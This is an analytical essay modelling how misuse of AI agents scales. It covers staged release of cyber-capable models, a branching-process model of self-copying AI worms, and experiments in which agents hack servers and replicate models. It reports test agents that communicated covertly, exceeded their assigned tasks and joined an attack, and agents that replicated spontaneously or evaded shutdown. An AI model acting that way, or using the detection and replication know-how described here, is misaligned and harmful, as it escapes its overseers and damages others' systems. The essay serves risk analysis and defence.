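OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It released the model to selected organisations and then more widely, but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This delays criminals' access to the most dangerous functions while letting people use the model for other work. However, most defenders also get the public version, which may refuse to help them, as commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in.

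Anthropic has moved towards a similar arrangement. In October, it gave additional vetted security teams access to models with fewer safeguards. On 10 November, it released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Each such model can add to the backlog before maintainers have dealt with the flaws the previous one found.

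## Which structure fits misuse of autonomous agents?

An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The harm from its misuse may depend on how many people run agents, how many agents one person can run, or how fast a released agent copies itself.

If many people use agents for fraud, theft or extortion, the structure is per-actor, as it is for most cybercrime. Agents mainly raise the number of attempts each criminal can make. A fraudster who could contact 20 people a day might contact 2,000 with agents. Delaying his access by a year prevents 99 per cent of the contacts he would have made that year, even though he continues to commit fraud.

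### One person, thousands of agents

Counting people is misleading if some run far more agents than others. Suppose 1,000 people run ten agents each and one person runs 10,000. A restriction that stops everyone except that last person removes 99.9 per cent of the capable actors but only half of the agents. If every agent does the same harm per hour, the person with 10,000 agents does as much harm as the other thousand combined.

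Agents that cooperate may also achieve more than the same number working separately. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests how large such cooperation could be, though it was not malicious misuse. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and it went beyond the tasks OpenAI had set. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

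One agent handed out roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the group. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts, so the overall scale is more certain than the details. All the attackers came from one company's test, so keeping the same models from thousands of outsiders would not have made the group smaller.

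Computing power limits such a group more than the number of willing people does. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a chip that can run a capable small model at one to two dollars an hour. A thousand of these chips would cost between $9 million and $18 million a year. One chip can serve several agents, which lowers the cost of each, but most individuals still could not afford the total, while a state agency or a successful criminal gang could.

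Cloud companies can also notice a customer who rents a thousand chips, and developers can limit how many agents one customer runs on their service. These measures could reduce the harm without reducing the number of capable actors. They don't work against someone who runs agents on other people's computers without renting them.

### A release that copies itself

Suppose somebody releases a system that breaks into computers and copies itself onto them. Each copy makes further copies at an average rate r, and defenders shut down each copy at an average rate c. Does the system die out or establish itself?

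Let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either defenders shut the copy down before it reproduces, with probability c/(r + c), or it reproduces first, with probability r/(r + c). In the second case there are two copies, and the descendants of both have to disappear. Therefore

q = c/(r + c) + r/(r + c) × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = c/r. If r is at most c, the release always dies out. If r is greater than c, it establishes itself with probability

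1 − c/r

*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* explains that epidemiologists use the same formula for the chance that one infected person starts a major epidemic. In their version, r/c is the average number of people one person infects. With k independent releases, the chance that at least one establishes itself is 1 − (c/r)^k.

| r/c | One release | Five releases | Ten releases |
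|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 22% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | more than 99.99% |

The structure shifts from per-actor to first-attacker as r/c rises. When r is only slightly above c, preventing five of ten releases nearly halves the risk, which is close to a per-actor structure. At r = 1.2c, it lowers the risk from 84 per cent to 60. At r = 5c, the first release has a four in five chance of succeeding, and preventing five of the ten barely lowers the risk.

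Releases that die out can do harm too. If r is less than c, one release leads to a total of 1/(1 − r/c) copies on average, counting the original. That is two copies at r = 0.5c and ten at r = 0.9c. The totals from separate releases add up, so this harm is per-actor.

A high r/c makes the first *release* decisive, but the first person able to make one may never do so. If capable actors release such systems at a rate λ, then over A actor-years

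chance that one establishes itself = 1 − exp(−λA(1 − c/r))

Suppose 1,000 people have the capability and one in 10,000 uses it in a given year. Even at r = 5c, the chance that a release establishes itself that year is 7.7 per cent, and halving the number of holders lowers it to 3.9 per cent. A high r/c brings early saturation only when releases are common.

### Where the model is too simple

The model keeps both rates constant, but defenders would presumably react to an outbreak by fixing flaws. *Quantifying infectious disease epidemic risks* gives a formula for epidemics whose rate of spread changes over time. In the notation used here, the chance that a release establishes itself is

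1 / (1 + ∫ c × exp(−∫ (r(u) − c) du) dt)

where the outer integral starts at the time of release and the inner one runs from then until t. A constant r gives 1 − c/r again. If repairs bring r below c and keep it there, the outer integral grows without limit and the chance falls to zero. Every release then dies out eventually, and the harm depends on how far it spreads first.

If copies last two weeks on average and r = 5c, the number of copies from a release that survives its first few days doubles about every two and a half days. That is roughly a 4,000-fold increase in a month, unless the vulnerable computers run out. The model leaves out this limit because it assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

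It also assumes that releases succeed or fail independently. In practice, copies of the same program have the same weaknesses, and a repair that stops one may stop them all. Suppose r is the same for every release and is equally likely to be 5c or 0.5c. One release then has a 40 per cent chance of establishing itself, and ten have a 50 per cent chance, because none can succeed if r is below c. Treating the ten as independent would give 99.4 per cent.

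Finally, the harm from a release that establishes itself depends on what the copies do. Stealing a little computing power for years would be a nuisance, but destroying hospital records would be far worse. The first release settles the outcome only if it does most of the damage that later ones could have done.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Britain's AISI tests the necessary skills one at a time, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. An agent may have to pass a financial company's identity checks, for example, or buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

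These were simplified tasks in controlled environments, and UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. They were also worst at the later steps, which involve installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to them. If a sequence has four steps and each succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 13 per cent of the time.

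UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try to unprompted. Failure is more informative, because a system that cannot perform a necessary step probably cannot replicate. UK AISI proposes using the tests to identify such systems.

Newer experiments cover the whole sequence. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a server with a simple flaw, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. Both copied an open-weight model, since Claude has no access to its own parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single chip, copied itself in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, or 27 per cent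 of all runs.

In another test, one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada started a chain of copies that reached the United States, Finland and India. Each new server had a different flaw. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before Air and colleagues stopped it.

A copy can keep trying until somebody shuts it down, so r can exceed c even if only 33 per cent of attempts succeed. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If copies could spread that fast and survive that long outside the laboratory, r would be hundreds of times c.

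But the agents in these experiments started with the address of a vulnerable, undefended server that had the right chips. In reality they would have to find one, and Air and colleagues expect that search to be the main bottleneck but did not test it. If defenders shut down copies at a constant rate, a median of ten days implies an average life of about 14. A copy would then have to capture a new server more than once every 14 days for r to exceed c, and about once every three days for r to reach 5c. The ten-day figure may be too long, since a program that takes over expensive chips is easier to notice than an intruder who is quietly spying. It may also be too short, since defenders can detect an intruder without removing every copy.

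An AI-driven worm can spread to computers that can't run its AI model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one whose copies on such computers send their requests to infected machines that can run the model. They released it 15 times, for a week each, in an isolated network of 33 machines with planted security flaws. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of the machines, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

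Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because of mistakes in the attack code, but the copies could return to a machine until one of them got in. The worm could also read about flaws made public after its model was trained, and exploit them. Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right fixes was enough to stop them. Fixing a single flaw would lower r much less for a worm that can look for others.

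These results are more informative about r than about c, because the experiment measured whether the worm could find flaws, exploit them and copy itself, but not how quickly defenders could remove it. The planted flaws made spreading easier than it would be in a well-kept network. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm no means of hiding, which a real attacker would probably add. The spread may also have been unrealistically fast because a shared pool of chips ran the AI model in the main experiment. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a newly captured machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

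In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, which Air and colleagues summarize as involving autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Since then, Anthropic has removed replication from the capabilities that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has stopped using it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Neither change affects a person who downloads an open-weight model and releases it on purpose.

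An agent might also start copying itself even if its owner isn't malicious. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic workplace pressures. According to Air and colleagues, over half tried to replicate when they had access to a server cluster. The paper distinguishes the ability to replicate from the risk, which it measures by how often agents replicate excessively and by how much. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. If such attempts became common, everyone who ran an agent would add to the release rate, and screening customers for bad intentions would do little to lower it.

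### If AI speeds up AI research

A stolen model's capabilities are normally fixed and become less dangerous as defences improve. That would change if the model could do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that could, within about a year, improve themselves or other systems enough to be able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need little computing power and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

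This might be possible because agents could discover better algorithms, which would make them better at discovering more, or because they could produce training data, learn from it and then produce better data. In either case, a leaked system could keep getting more dangerous for months or years after the leak, and a thief would not need a team of expert researchers to develop it.

Early access would then be worth much more than it is today. Suppose two groups improve their systems at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader's system is 1.4 times as capable if some measure of capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months. A group that gained access a year after everyone else might be unable to catch up before the leader had settled the outcome.

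Slowing the later spread would achieve little against an early thief with catastrophic aims. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and AI systems that try to copy themselves out. They expect this security to take years to build. But if a responsible developer is first, the advantage of early access could make delay more useful. Keeping thieves out for a year could leave them permanently behind, and the developer could use its lead to help defenders. Early access is therefore decisively harmful only if one of the earliest holders wants to do harm or loses control of the system.

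Clymer and colleagues call these mechanisms speculative and accept that AI may never reach this threshold. Their definition of the threshold is also unclear about how much compute is needed. It describes "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, which would exclude almost everyone. If they meant a hundredth of what those developers use, far more groups would have enough.

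Bergal feared that dangerous AI would come from many groups at once. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, imagines that a very large number of people learn to build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities) before anybody can build a safe version. She thinks this is particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI.
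- Progress depends more on software than on computing power.
- Individuals get much more computing power, and unsafe AGI is the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

In a related scenario, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect people from the unsafe systems that soon follow.

Suppose each group able to build AGI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The risk of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent with five groups, 64 per cent with fifty and over 99.99 per cent with five hundred, so keeping the number of groups small would be extremely valuable. Bergal thought that AGI was much more likely to end in an existential disaster if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could build it.

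She offered the scenario as an intuition, based on how quickly smaller teams were reproducing the results of large organisations in 2020. Open-weight models have since stayed close behind the leading models, which fits the idea that results are reproduced quickly. But people can run a downloaded model without being able to build the next one, so the spread of open-weight models is not yet evidence that thousands of groups could build AGI.

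Both arguments depend on software improving quickly without huge amounts of computing power. They differ over whether the improvements stay secret. If rivals copy each advance within weeks, no early holder keeps a decisive lead, and the danger comes from the growing number of builders. If advances stay secret, the danger comes mainly from the first few holders.

### Computing power, detection and stronger defenders

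A shortage of computing power would weaken both arguments. If better algorithms can only be tested in large experiments, a thief with a few dozen chips cannot improve a stolen model quickly, and most of Bergal's potential builders cannot finish a dangerous model. Limits on chips could then keep the number of builders low for longer than limits on published models could.

The same shortage limits self-copying systems. Air and colleagues note that few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and that larger models need more of them. However, capable models are getting smaller. The two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in the tests are small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card, so this protection may not last.

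Detection raises c. Copying the largest Qwen model in the tests means moving about 119 gigabytes, and the new copy then uses the victim's chips heavily. Defenders could look for both signs, but companies that work with AI routinely move large files and run their chips hard, and the agents used several methods to transfer the files. Human investigators would also struggle to keep up with a system that makes a new copy every hour.

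A modest investment in better detection could be decisive against a system whose r is barely above c, but nearly useless against one that spreads easily. If r = 1.2c, removing copies 20 per cent faster makes every release die out. If r = 5c, the same improvement only lowers a single release's chance of success from 80 per cent to 76 per cent.

Defenders may also have stronger models than attackers, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Defenders could use these models to search their own networks for flaws before attackers do, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws. Clymer and colleagues add that wider access to AI can strengthen defences, though they are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

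Finding flaws lowers r only if somebody fixes them, and the backlog in open-source software shows how long that can take. Suppose r is proportional to the number of vulnerable computers and starts at 5c. Repairing half of those computers would lower the chance that a release establishes itself from 80 per cent to 60. Owners would have to repair four fifths of the original number before every release died out.
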